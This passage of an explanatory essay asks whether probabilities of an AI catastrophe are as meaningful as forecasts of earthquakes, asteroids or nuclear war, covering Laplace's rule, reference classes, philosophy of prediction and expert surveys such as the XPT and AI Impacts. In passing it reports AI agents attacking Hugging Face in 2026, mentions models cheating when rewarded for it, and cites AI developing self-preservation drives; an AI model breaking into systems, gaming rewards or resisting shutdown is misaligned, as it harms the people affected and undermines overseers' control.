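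This law also fails when extended too far. The world has about one earthquake a year of magnitude 8 or more, so the law would predict one of magnitude 10 every century. But according to *ShakeAlert*, a US Geological Survey page, magnitude 10 cannot happen because no known fault is long enough. A forecast based only on past earthquakes would therefore be wrong, and knowledge of how earthquakes work corrects it.

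USGS expects California to have an earthquake of about magnitude 6.7 or more every 6.3 years on average, and gives a 7% chance of one of magnitude 8 or more within 30 years. Applying the Gutenberg-Richter law mechanically to the 6.3-year figure, with b equal to 1, would make that chance about 21%, but the agency uses a detailed model of the state's faults instead. The previous version of its forecast, from 2008, gave an average of 4.8 years and a 4.7% chance. The estimates changed mainly because the newer model allows one earthquake to spread across several faults, an improvement in the theory that raised the estimated chance of the rarest earthquakes by about half.

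Nobody can say when the next large earthquake will come. A prediction has to name a time, a place and a magnitude, and according to the USGS, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. Swarms of small earthquakes or strange animal behaviour sometimes come before a large earthquake, but far more often none follows. Several decades ago, Chinese officials acted on such signs before a large earthquake, and many people survived because they slept outdoors. The next large earthquake in China had no warning signs and killed thousands.

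Seismologists can still say when the danger is higher than usual. During active periods, their forecasts can give probabilities up to 1,000 times the long-term level (Jordan, 2013, *The Value, Protocols, and Scientific Ethics of Earthquake Forecasting*). Even then, the chance usually stays below 1% a day, according to *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, the report of an international commission.

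People can easily misunderstand such a risk, as they did in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. Small earthquakes had shaken the area for months when one of magnitude 4.1 struck on March 30. A committee of experts met the next day. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, they reportedly concluded that the small earthquakes did not make a major one more likely and that no action was necessary. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection department, played down the danger in public. On April 6 an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people, the toll given in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013).

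In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter. The prosecution had accused them of giving "inaccurate, incomplete and contradictory" information about the danger, not of failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court later cleared the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two. Italy's highest court acquitted the six for good in 2015 and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). Lucy Jones, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, approved of the appeal verdict but told Physics World that scientists must take responsibility for how they communicate information about such dangers.

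Suppose a swarm of small earthquakes raises the chance of a large one in the coming week from one in 10,000 to one in 100. An official can truthfully say that a large earthquake remains unlikely and that nobody can predict it. But someone deciding whether to sleep in an old stone house would want to know that the danger is 100 times as high as usual. Critics of AI forecasts can make the same mistake as the official if they treat the fact that nobody can predict a catastrophe as proof that its probability is low.

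### Nuclear war and politics

Nuclear war resembles a rogue AI more closely than natural disasters do, because people would have to cause it and there are hardly any past cases to count. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, when no other country had any, and no country has used one in war since. Historians can add close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but they disagree about how close each came to nuclear war.

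People give probabilities for nuclear war. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two. Nobody can test that estimate, since the crisis happened only once. It was still more useful than no estimate to officials deciding how far to push the Soviet Union, because a leader who thought the chance was one in a thousand would have taken greater risks.

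For more ordinary political events, forecasters can usually find at least loosely similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but Tetlock said a forecaster could look at how often negotiations fail, or how often countries withdraw from international agreements or are forced to change currency. These rates can differ, so the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each.

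She also learns fairly soon whether she was right. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022. The invasion began 13 days later. One correct forecast proves little. People can build a track record by answering hundreds of such questions, but nobody has a record like that for nuclear wars.

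### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to get a probability from a short or empty record. If an event has happened s times in n trials, his rule puts the chance that it happens on the next trial at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is why the bent coin's chance of heads rises above 90% after ten heads in a row. The rule gives 11/12, or about 92%. It never gives 0% or 100%, however one-sided the record is.

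It assumes that before the first trial, every possible rate p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. A record of n years without the event has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, so low rates explain the record better than high ones and should get more weight. Using these weights to average p gives

∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's formula for an event that has never happened. By the same reasoning, the chance that the event happens at least once in the next ten years is 10/(n + 11).

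| Event that has not happened | Start of the count | Years | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another nuclear war | 1945 | 81 | 1.2% | 11% |
| AI catastrophe | 1956, when AI became a field of research | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Late 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 4 | 17% | 67% |
| Human extinction from any cause | The origin of the species | About 300,000 | 0.0003% | 0.003% |

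Both rows for AI count zero catastrophes, but the yearly chance is 12 times as high in one as in the other because the counts start in different years. Neither starting year is obviously right. Programs of the 1950s could not have killed millions of people, so the lack of a catastrophe in those years is little evidence that later AI is safe. But ChatGPT couldn't have taken over the world in 2022 either. If the danger began when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there is no complete year to count, and the rule gives a yearly chance of 50%.

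The nuclear figure is more stable but also depends on definitions. The 81 years begin after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If we count 1945 as a year with a nuclear war, the record is one such year in 82 and the chance doubles to 2.4%. Statisticians sometimes start from a different assumption that gives more weight to very low and very high rates, which changes the formula to (s + ½)/(n + 1) and halves the nuclear figure in the table to 0.6%.

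The calculation uses no information about AI, so it gives the same 12% chance in ten years for any event that has not happened since 1956, such as an alien landing. Its closeness to Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a coincidence and does not support his estimate.

Laplace knew his rule was only for people with no other information. He applied it to the sunrise, assuming 5,000 years of recorded history, and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that someone who understood the motion of the planets should be far more confident. Likewise, anyone with real knowledge of how AI systems work should use that knowledge, but the rule provides no way to do so.

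titotal describes a related mistake with an imaginary friend, Ed, who has to guess the chance that the volcano under Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so he is wrong by a factor of 700. Being ignorant of an event does not make it moderately likely. Geologists can correct Ed because they have dated past eruptions, but if he makes the same mistake about AI, nobody can show him by how much.

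### Which past cases count?

The choice between 1956 and 2022 is an example of the reference-class problem. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, describe the trade-off in choosing a class. A broad class has many cases, so its rate is reliable, but most of them may differ from the event in question. The cases in a narrow class are more relevant, but there are fewer of them. For example, the yearly number of terrorist attacks in the world is easier to forecast than the number of terrorist kidnappings in one week.

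Some reference classes are also out of date, because the conditions that produced their cases have changed. A class of past events will usually lack the worst ones, since very rare events are unlikely to have happened during the recorded period. It cannot include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

Narayanan and Kapoor list the reference classes that people have tried for AI risk: animal extinctions, changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. They argue that none of these helps us judge whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the two main uncertainties. The comparison with animal extinctions, for example, has the same weakness as the one with chimpanzees, because no animal chose how to build humans.

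Someone who thinks these predictions are just as reasonable can reply that people tend to see their own case as special. Goodwin and Wright cite a study in which more than 80% of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or higher, although only about 33% of new businesses survived. The entrepreneurs focused on what made their own plans different and ignored what those plans had in common with others. People who call AI unprecedented may be doing the same.

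This reply has some merit, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. But the entrepreneurs ignored a reference class that closely fitted their question and had many cases and a known rate. With AI, people who look hard for such a class still disagree about which to use. A forecaster wouldn't need to settle that if the plausible classes gave similar rates, but changing only the starting year moves the estimate from 1.4% to 50%.

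### No accepted theory, and a moving target

Theory can make up for a lack of cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers could calculate the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth without having seen it hit anything. Theories about AI are only partial. Some researchers estimate when AI will match humans by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than anything in the asteroid models. Even a correct date would not show whether people will lose control of AI. Instrumental convergence is more directly relevant to that question, but it predicts a tendency without giving a rate, and David Thorstad disputes the attempts to prove it.

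A more mathematical theory would not necessarily help. Goodwin and Wright note that financial modellers often assume that changes in share prices follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. On that assumption, the crash of October 1987 should happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe. The models were precise and based on plenty of data, but they used the wrong distribution.

AI is also changing quickly. The faults under California will be nearly the same in 30 years, so past earthquakes are a good guide to future rates. An AI system of 2030 may differ more from the agents of 2026 than those agents do from the first ChatGPT. titotal notes that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far, as with terrorism, would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe present systems, and the warnings are mainly about future ones.

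### The missing baseline

Unlike a forecast of an asteroid's path, a forecast about AI may change the outcome it predicts. If a warning leads people to take precautions that prevent a catastrophe, it will look mistaken even though it was right about what would otherwise have happened.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay turned this into an argument that all such probabilities are entirely useless. For an asteroid, a forecaster can leave out human action and estimate the chance that it will hit if nobody does anything. That figure is more useful than the overall chance of an impact. If people were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the overall chance would be close to zero, but they would still need to deflect them. For climate change, a forecaster can assume that emissions continue as if nobody cared about the warming. But AI wouldn't exist without human action,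 so leaving that out also removes the risk. A forecaster also can't easily assume that developers will build more capable systems without making them more controllable, since customers want products that do as they ask.

A risk can still be forecast when it depends on how people respond to warnings. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if governments and companies ignore a warning and 2% if they act on it, and that they are equally likely to do either. The overall chance is then 11%. All three figures are meaningful, and a forecaster can give any of them as long as she states her assumptions about people's behaviour. For example, the Harvard survey by Greg Kestin and Soares asked about a future in which companies develop AI largely unimpeded.

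AI forecasts have no natural baseline. "Largely unimpeded" could mean present laws, no laws, or present laws with ever more commercial testing, and each would justify a different estimate. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore give different estimates because they assume different reactions to it. The same problem affects forecasts of nuclear war, since a frightening estimate may lead governments to negotiate. It barely affects earthquake forecasts, because precautions save lives but do not prevent earthquakes.

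### Prediction and prophecy

Some philosophers think a forecast like Hubinger's differs in kind from an astronomer's. Karl Popper distinguished scientific predictions, which are conditional, from prophecies, which are unconditional claims about the course of history. For example, a scientist can predict that if someone heats water in a sealed vessel, the pressure will rise. Astronomers can make unconditional predictions far ahead, but Popper thought they could do so only because the solar system is nearly isolated from outside influences and repeats its motions, neither of which is true of human societies.

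Popper also argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that the course of history depends on what people discover, and that nobody can predict a discovery in detail without already having made it. The physicist David Deutsch develops this idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation of how something works, and a prophecy if it depends on knowledge that nobody can have yet. Whether a superintelligence would escape control depends partly on ideas about alignment that nobody has had, so on this view an unconditional probability of escape in the next decade is a prophecy.

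But this argument applies equally to reassuring forecasts. If nobody can know what researchers will discover, we can't be sure they will learn to align superintelligence in time. Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement about probability themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. They promise an argument for this claim later, but another reader asked how they could be confident about it if such forecasts are so unreliable.

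Popper's point also has a limit, because people can sometimes forecast how often discoveries will happen without knowing what they will be. A drug company can know that about one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually reaches patients, even though it can't know which of its new compounds will work. These forecasts require a class of similar cases, and nobody has one for the alignment of superintelligence.

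In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations in which people can measure the probability and "uncertainty" for those in which they can't. A factory owner who knows how many of her bottles burst each year faces a risk and can insure against it. If she is deciding whether to build a second factory, she faces uncertainty, because there is no group of similar decisions from which to measure the probability. Knight recognised probabilities from calculation, probabilities from counting, and mere estimates, which nearly match Narayanan and Kapoor's three categories of theory, past cases and judgement. By his standard, extinction by AI and nuclear war are both matters of uncertainty.

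Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, reply that an event can have a probability even if nobody has measured how often it happens. In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that the main requirement is coherence, which means that a person's probabilities must be consistent with one another. Suppose someone would pay 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a war breaks out this year, and 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.10 and is certain to get back only $1, so she loses ten cents. She avoids this certain loss if her prices add up to a dollar. The argument doesn't depend on how often wars happen, so it also applies to events that have never happened before.

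This method is hard to apply to extinction because nobody would be left to collect on the bet, although a forecaster can still compare its likelihood with that of drawing a red ball from an urn. The larger problem is that coherence is a weak requirement. Someone who gives extinction 0.001% and survival 99.999% is coherent, and so is Roman Yampolskiy, who puts doom at 99.99%, if he gives survival 0.01%. The Bayesian argument is a reply to the view that a probability for a one-off event is meaningless, but it gives no reason to believe a particular number.

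Vermeer is therefore right to call Hubinger's figure a prophecy in Popper's sense, but that does not make it irrational to hold. Narrower claims about AI can be scientific predictions by Popper's standard. "If developers reward a model for cheating, it will cheat more often" is conditional, and researchers can test it in a week. A forecast based on many such tested claims would deserve more trust than one based on intuition, although the final step to a catastrophe would still be a judgement.

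### How far parity holds

| Forecast | Past cases | Theory | Feedback | Human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Thousands of small impacts and more than 11,000 known asteroids over about 140 metres | Gravity, which is very reliable | Often within days or weeks | None on the natural path; a spacecraft might change it |
| Earthquake rates | Long records of small and medium earthquakes | Good for long-term rates, poor for single earthquakes | Constant for small earthquakes, over decades for large ones | Little on the shaking, a lot on the number of deaths |
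| Political events within a year or so | Many loosely similar ones | Weak | Within months | Large |
| Nuclear war | One war, plus close calls that historians dispute | Weak and disputed | Almost none | Almost total |
| Catastrophe from a rogue general intelligence | None, although the incidents of 2026 bear on some of the steps | Partial and disputed | Some on abilities and misbehaviour, none on the catastrophe | Total, including whether anyone builds it |

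Predictions of a rogue AI are less reasonable than forecasts of asteroid impacts or earthquake rates. If an astronomer gives a 3% chance of impact, other astronomers can repeat the calculation, and new observations will soon correct it. An AI researcher's 3% chance of extinction can't be checked in this way. Seismologists don't claim to know when the next earthquake will come, so a forecast that confidently named the year of a rogue AI would be less reasonable than what they do.

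The argument holds fairly well for nuclear war. Forecasts of nuclear war and of AI catastrophe both have almost no record behind them, rely on disputed ideas about how people or machines would behave, and can change the outcome they describe. The nuclear forecasts have slightly firmer grounds, since the weapons exist, governments have used them, and their effect on a city is roughly known. Someone who accepts, as a rough estimate, that nuclear war has perhaps a 1% chance each year can't consistently reject every probability for an AI catastrophe just because one has never happened. They can reasonably ask for a wider range and for the arguments behind the estimate.

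## What probabilities do experts and forecasters give, and why do they differ so much?

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Superforecasters are people with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions about world events that resolved within two years. There are newer and larger surveys, but most ask about different outcomes, so their figures don't simply replace these two.

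### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and existential risk in general. They made forecasts, explained their reasons and argued with one another, and could earn money by persuading others. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years.

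According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

A reader who commented on the announcement noted that the nuclear experts put the chance of extinction by nuclear war at 0.55%, or 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For extinction by AI, the AI experts' figure was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. Since specialists in both fields were more pessimistic than the generalists by about the same factor, an explanation that applies only to AI, such as the influence of films about killer robots, can't account for the whole gap.

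### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. About half of them (1,321) gave their probability that future progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a comparably severe and lasting "disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kestin and Soares compared their Harvard audience's answers with these.

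The other half of the sample got one of two narrower versions, limited either to disasters that result from people's inability to control AI or to the next 100 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, mentions that one version drew a median of 10%, which must have been a narrower one, since the general version drew 5%. But a narrower event can't be more probable than a wider one that includes it. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have had similar beliefs, and the difference probably comes from the wording.

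The survey's date estimates are even more sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers' median date for machines that can do everything people do shifted by more than 69 years when they were asked instead about the full automation of labour.

AI Impacts conducted its latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general version. The median had doubled in a year, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. With all three versions combined, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If a few dozen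 had said 5% instead, the median would have stayed below 10%. The share who gave at least a one-in-four chance, 26%, is more informative.

These figures cover disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts added "disempowerment" to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. It admits that this makes it unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and suspects that the share is low, because some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. The general version of the question also has no deadline, whereas the XPT's question ended in 2100. Both differences should make the researchers' figures higher than the XPT's, even if everyone had the same beliefs.

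More researchers worry about some less extreme dangers. In the 2024 round, 83% thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. AI Impacts considers that survey's methods weaker than its own, partly because only 4% of the people contacted for it replied.

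*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the researchers' question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models' agreement with the latest human median is not independent evidence, because they are trained on human writing, including much about these surveys.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which asked about AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The medians in the table come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, which dates the answers to late spring 2026. That was before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

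| Survey | Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| XPT, 2022 | Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| XPT, 2022 | More than 10% of people die | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT, 2022 | More than 10% of people die | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Panel, 2026 | At least 10% of people die | AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
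| Panel, 2026 | At least 10% of people die | Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The 2026 wave gives no figure for extinction, but if the panel's experts are consistent, their median for extinction by 2100 can't be above the 5% they gave for the wider outcome, which includes extinction.

The experts' median for a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% to 5%, while the superforecasters' median hardly changed. The two expert samples contain different people, so the fall doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, while the XPT drew many of its experts from circles that already took existential risk seriously. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, even though having only four years left instead of eight should have lowered it.

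When the institute asked the panel to assume rapid progress in AI, both groups' probabilities roughly doubled, so part of the remaining disagreement may be about how fast AI will improve. Rogue AI was only one of the routes to so many deaths that panel members described. The others were engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and a nuclear conflict that AI makes worse. One member thought the most plausible routes would involve human decisions. The 5% is therefore too high as an estimate for a rogue general intelligence alone.

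A lower threshold for catastrophe produces much higher probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. A catastrophic outcome could be more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a level of damage that Hurricane Katrina exceeded. Assuming the world carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years. Assuming practical precautions, they gave five risks more than a 10% chance. These estimates are compatible with the panel's 0.3% by 2030, because the panel's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people.

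### What a median hides

The median is the middle answer, and it doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are. Five forecasters who say 0.3%, 0.35%, 0.4%, 0.45% and 0.5% have a median of 0.4%. So do five who say 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 10% and 60%.

The XPT's answers look much more like the second set. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance of extinction by AI by 2100, the highest answer was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. More than one in ten gave less than one in five million. Of the 29 AI experts, two gave far lower answers than the rest. The others ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty, with roughly equal numbers between 0.1% and 1%, between 1% and 10%, and between 10% and 100%. If their answers were spread perfectly evenly in this way, the median would be about 3%, which matches the reported one, but a quarter of the answers would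 be below 0.6% and another quarter above 18%. The statement "AI experts think the risk is 3%" is therefore true of very few AI experts.

The practical disagreement is smaller than the factor of 100 billion suggests, because someone who says one in a million and someone who says one in a trillion would probably both ignore the danger. For most purposes, the disagreement that matters is between people who say less than 0.1% and people who say 10% or more, and the XPT included many of both.

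This spread also explains why the AI researchers' mean is higher than their median, since a minority gave very high answers that pull the mean up. The median shows what a typical researcher believes. Someone who considers each researcher equally likely to be right needs the mean to make decisions, as with Alex Bates's simulated risks.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also found that the format of a question can change the answer. It asked members of the public to estimate the chance that humanity goes extinct from any cause by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 30 million, roughly a million times lower.

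The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. One reader of the institute's announcement blamed the format, because people see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds. Another reader suspected the examples, and proposed showing some people percentages next to very rare events and others odds next to common ones, such as a coin landing tails. A complete test would need four groups, one for each combination of format and examples.

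The lower estimate isn't necessarily the better one. Laplace's rule, applied to the 300,000 years our species has survived, gives about a 0.025% chance of extinction by 2100. That is 200 times lower than 5% but more than 7,000 times higher than 1 in 30 million, and it doesn't account for any of the dangers people have created recently.

It is unclear how much of this applies to experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the XPT, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still change the estimates a lot. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of only 100, their 3% would become 0.03%.

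AI Impacts doubts that the researchers it surveyed wrote 5% when they meant something tiny. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they too meant one in a million. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject had had more time to come across other examples of small probabilities, yet their answers were similar to or slightly higher than the others'. These are good reasons to think that the effect is smaller among researchers, but AI Impacts did not test this by asking them for odds.

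### Why months of argument changed so little

The XPT's participants had four months to exchange arguments, but hardly anyone changed their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, and makes more sense if they looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. That bias is harder to detect when nobody will check the forecasts for decades. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

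The first of these findings has an innocent explanation, since anyone who thinks the danger comes from systems nobody has built yet should give low probabilities for the next few years and high ones for later. The second is harder to explain away and suggests that worried people mostly talk to one another. Joseph Carlsmith had the same suspicion about his own estimate.

The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. Participants who commented on the announcement complained about slow written threads and hasty notes from teammates they didn't know. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the details of the question.

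The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried a smaller and more intensive debate among 22 people who disagreed about the danger, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group, all experts in a relevant field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute traced the disagreement largely to differences in worldview, meaning general assumptions about how the world changes and how much evidence a startling prediction needs.

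The most and least worried participants in the XPT agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term questions. According to one reader, they disagreed mainly about whether to take an inside or an outside view of AI. People who take the outside view look at similar cases and how often predictions of a complete upheaval have come true. Those who take the inside view reason from the mechanism, asking what would stop a system more capable than people from achieving its goals. Both can read the same report about a hacked company without changing their minds, because one sees the usual early problems of a new technology and the other sees an early stage of the predicted process.

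In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students and found a similar division. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always turn off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. People who held one of the beliefs on either side tended to hold the others, and these beliefs correlated with their opinions about how soon anyone should build general AI.

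Of Field's respondents, 43% agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both. These views are consistent, since a person can think that a danger gets too much publicity and still want specialists to work on it.

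Field argues that sceptics may often be unfamiliar with the arguments. In his detailed results, 21% of the experts knew the concept of instrumental convergence at least fairly well, though his abstract gives this figure as the share who had heard of it. People who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The difference was larger on some questions. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

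Worried people are more likely to read about safety, so the correlation doesn't show that learning about safety makes people worried. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, knew the terms far better than the others and disagreed much more strongly that the risk is overstated. This small group could therefore explain much of the correlation. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* acknowledges as its funder.

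Field also gave his respondents a short text to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, a clear warning from a respected computer scientist should have had more effect, although a few minutes of reading can't make someone familiar with the literature.

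### Knowledge or self-selection?

One possible explanation for the gap is that the experts know more. They have seen how training goes wrong and may notice dangers that generalists miss. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, where it is usually safe to expect nothing dramatic. That habit could mislead them about a technology that changes quickly. In 2022, only about 20% of them expected the philosopher Nick Bostrom to declare by 2050 that general AI existed. Four years later, OpenAI's president hinted that his company's newest model might mark its arrival. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the superforecasters' scepticism about general AI arriving by 2050 now looks less justified.

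Another explanation is that people who already feared AI were more likely to become experts on its dangers. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 computer science students give extinction by AI a 1% chance, that the other 100 give it 30%, and that studying the risk changes nobody's mind. If half of the worried students but only 2% of the others go into AI safety, the field gets 50 people who say 30% and 18 who say 1%, so its median estimate is 30%. The median would also be 30% if 68 unworried students had entered the field and 50 of them had raised their estimates to 30% because of what they found. A survey of the field can't distinguish between these two cases.

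Some groups are clearly selected in this way. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in the field, the median estimate among 59 attendees was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, published by the campaigning research group Palisade Research. Several gave high estimates, but Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that mostly those with something to say agreed to take part.

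Selection also affected the XPT. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unconventional ideas, which might make them more receptive to arguments about the end of the world. This is a guess, because nobody tested the participants' personalities.

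The surveys of AI researchers are less vulnerable to this objection. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the wording of their main question and notes connections with effective altruism. But AI Impacts invited every researcher it could find from its list of conferences and journals, paid people to answer, and said in the invitation only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate was also 5%.

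That last result is strong evidence that activists did not produce the survey's median, but it also weakens the claim that the median reflects expertise. If people who can hardly remember thinking about a question give the same answer as the whole group, many of the answers are probably quick guesses by people who know a lot about machine learning and little about this risk. Some selection bias may remain, since about 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply, and 90% in 2024. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. These researchers know the newest systems best, but they also chose to work there, so it is hard to say whether their absence raises or lowers the result.

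Another XPT finding gives some support to the superforecasters' lower figures. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute is testing whether this skill predicts accuracy on questions that nobody can check for decades. But people with typical opinions will find it easier to predict what others think, whether or not those opinions are correct. Some of the tournament's short-run questions have since resolved and allow a more direct comparison of the two groups. To separate knowledge from self-selection, researchers would have to ask the same students for their estimates before they choose a field and again after some have spent years working on AI safety.

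## How can a forecast be judged when its event may never be observed?

People usually choose between forecasters by waiting for the outcomes and grading the forecasts. Grades would be very useful for the XPT, where the AI experts gave extinction by AI about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did. Nobody can grade those forecasts, and the reasons are easier to see by first looking at a forecast that people can grade.

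A scoring rule, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it, is a function that takes a prediction and an outcome and gives a number. Forecasters mostly use two such rules:

Brier penalty = (p − y)²

Logarithmic penalty = −ln(the probability given to what happened)

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better under both rules, and a perfect forecast scores zero. (Many sites leave out the minus sign in the logarithmic rule, which makes higher scores better.) Suppose Ana gives a dam a 10% chance of failing this year and Ben gives it 1%.

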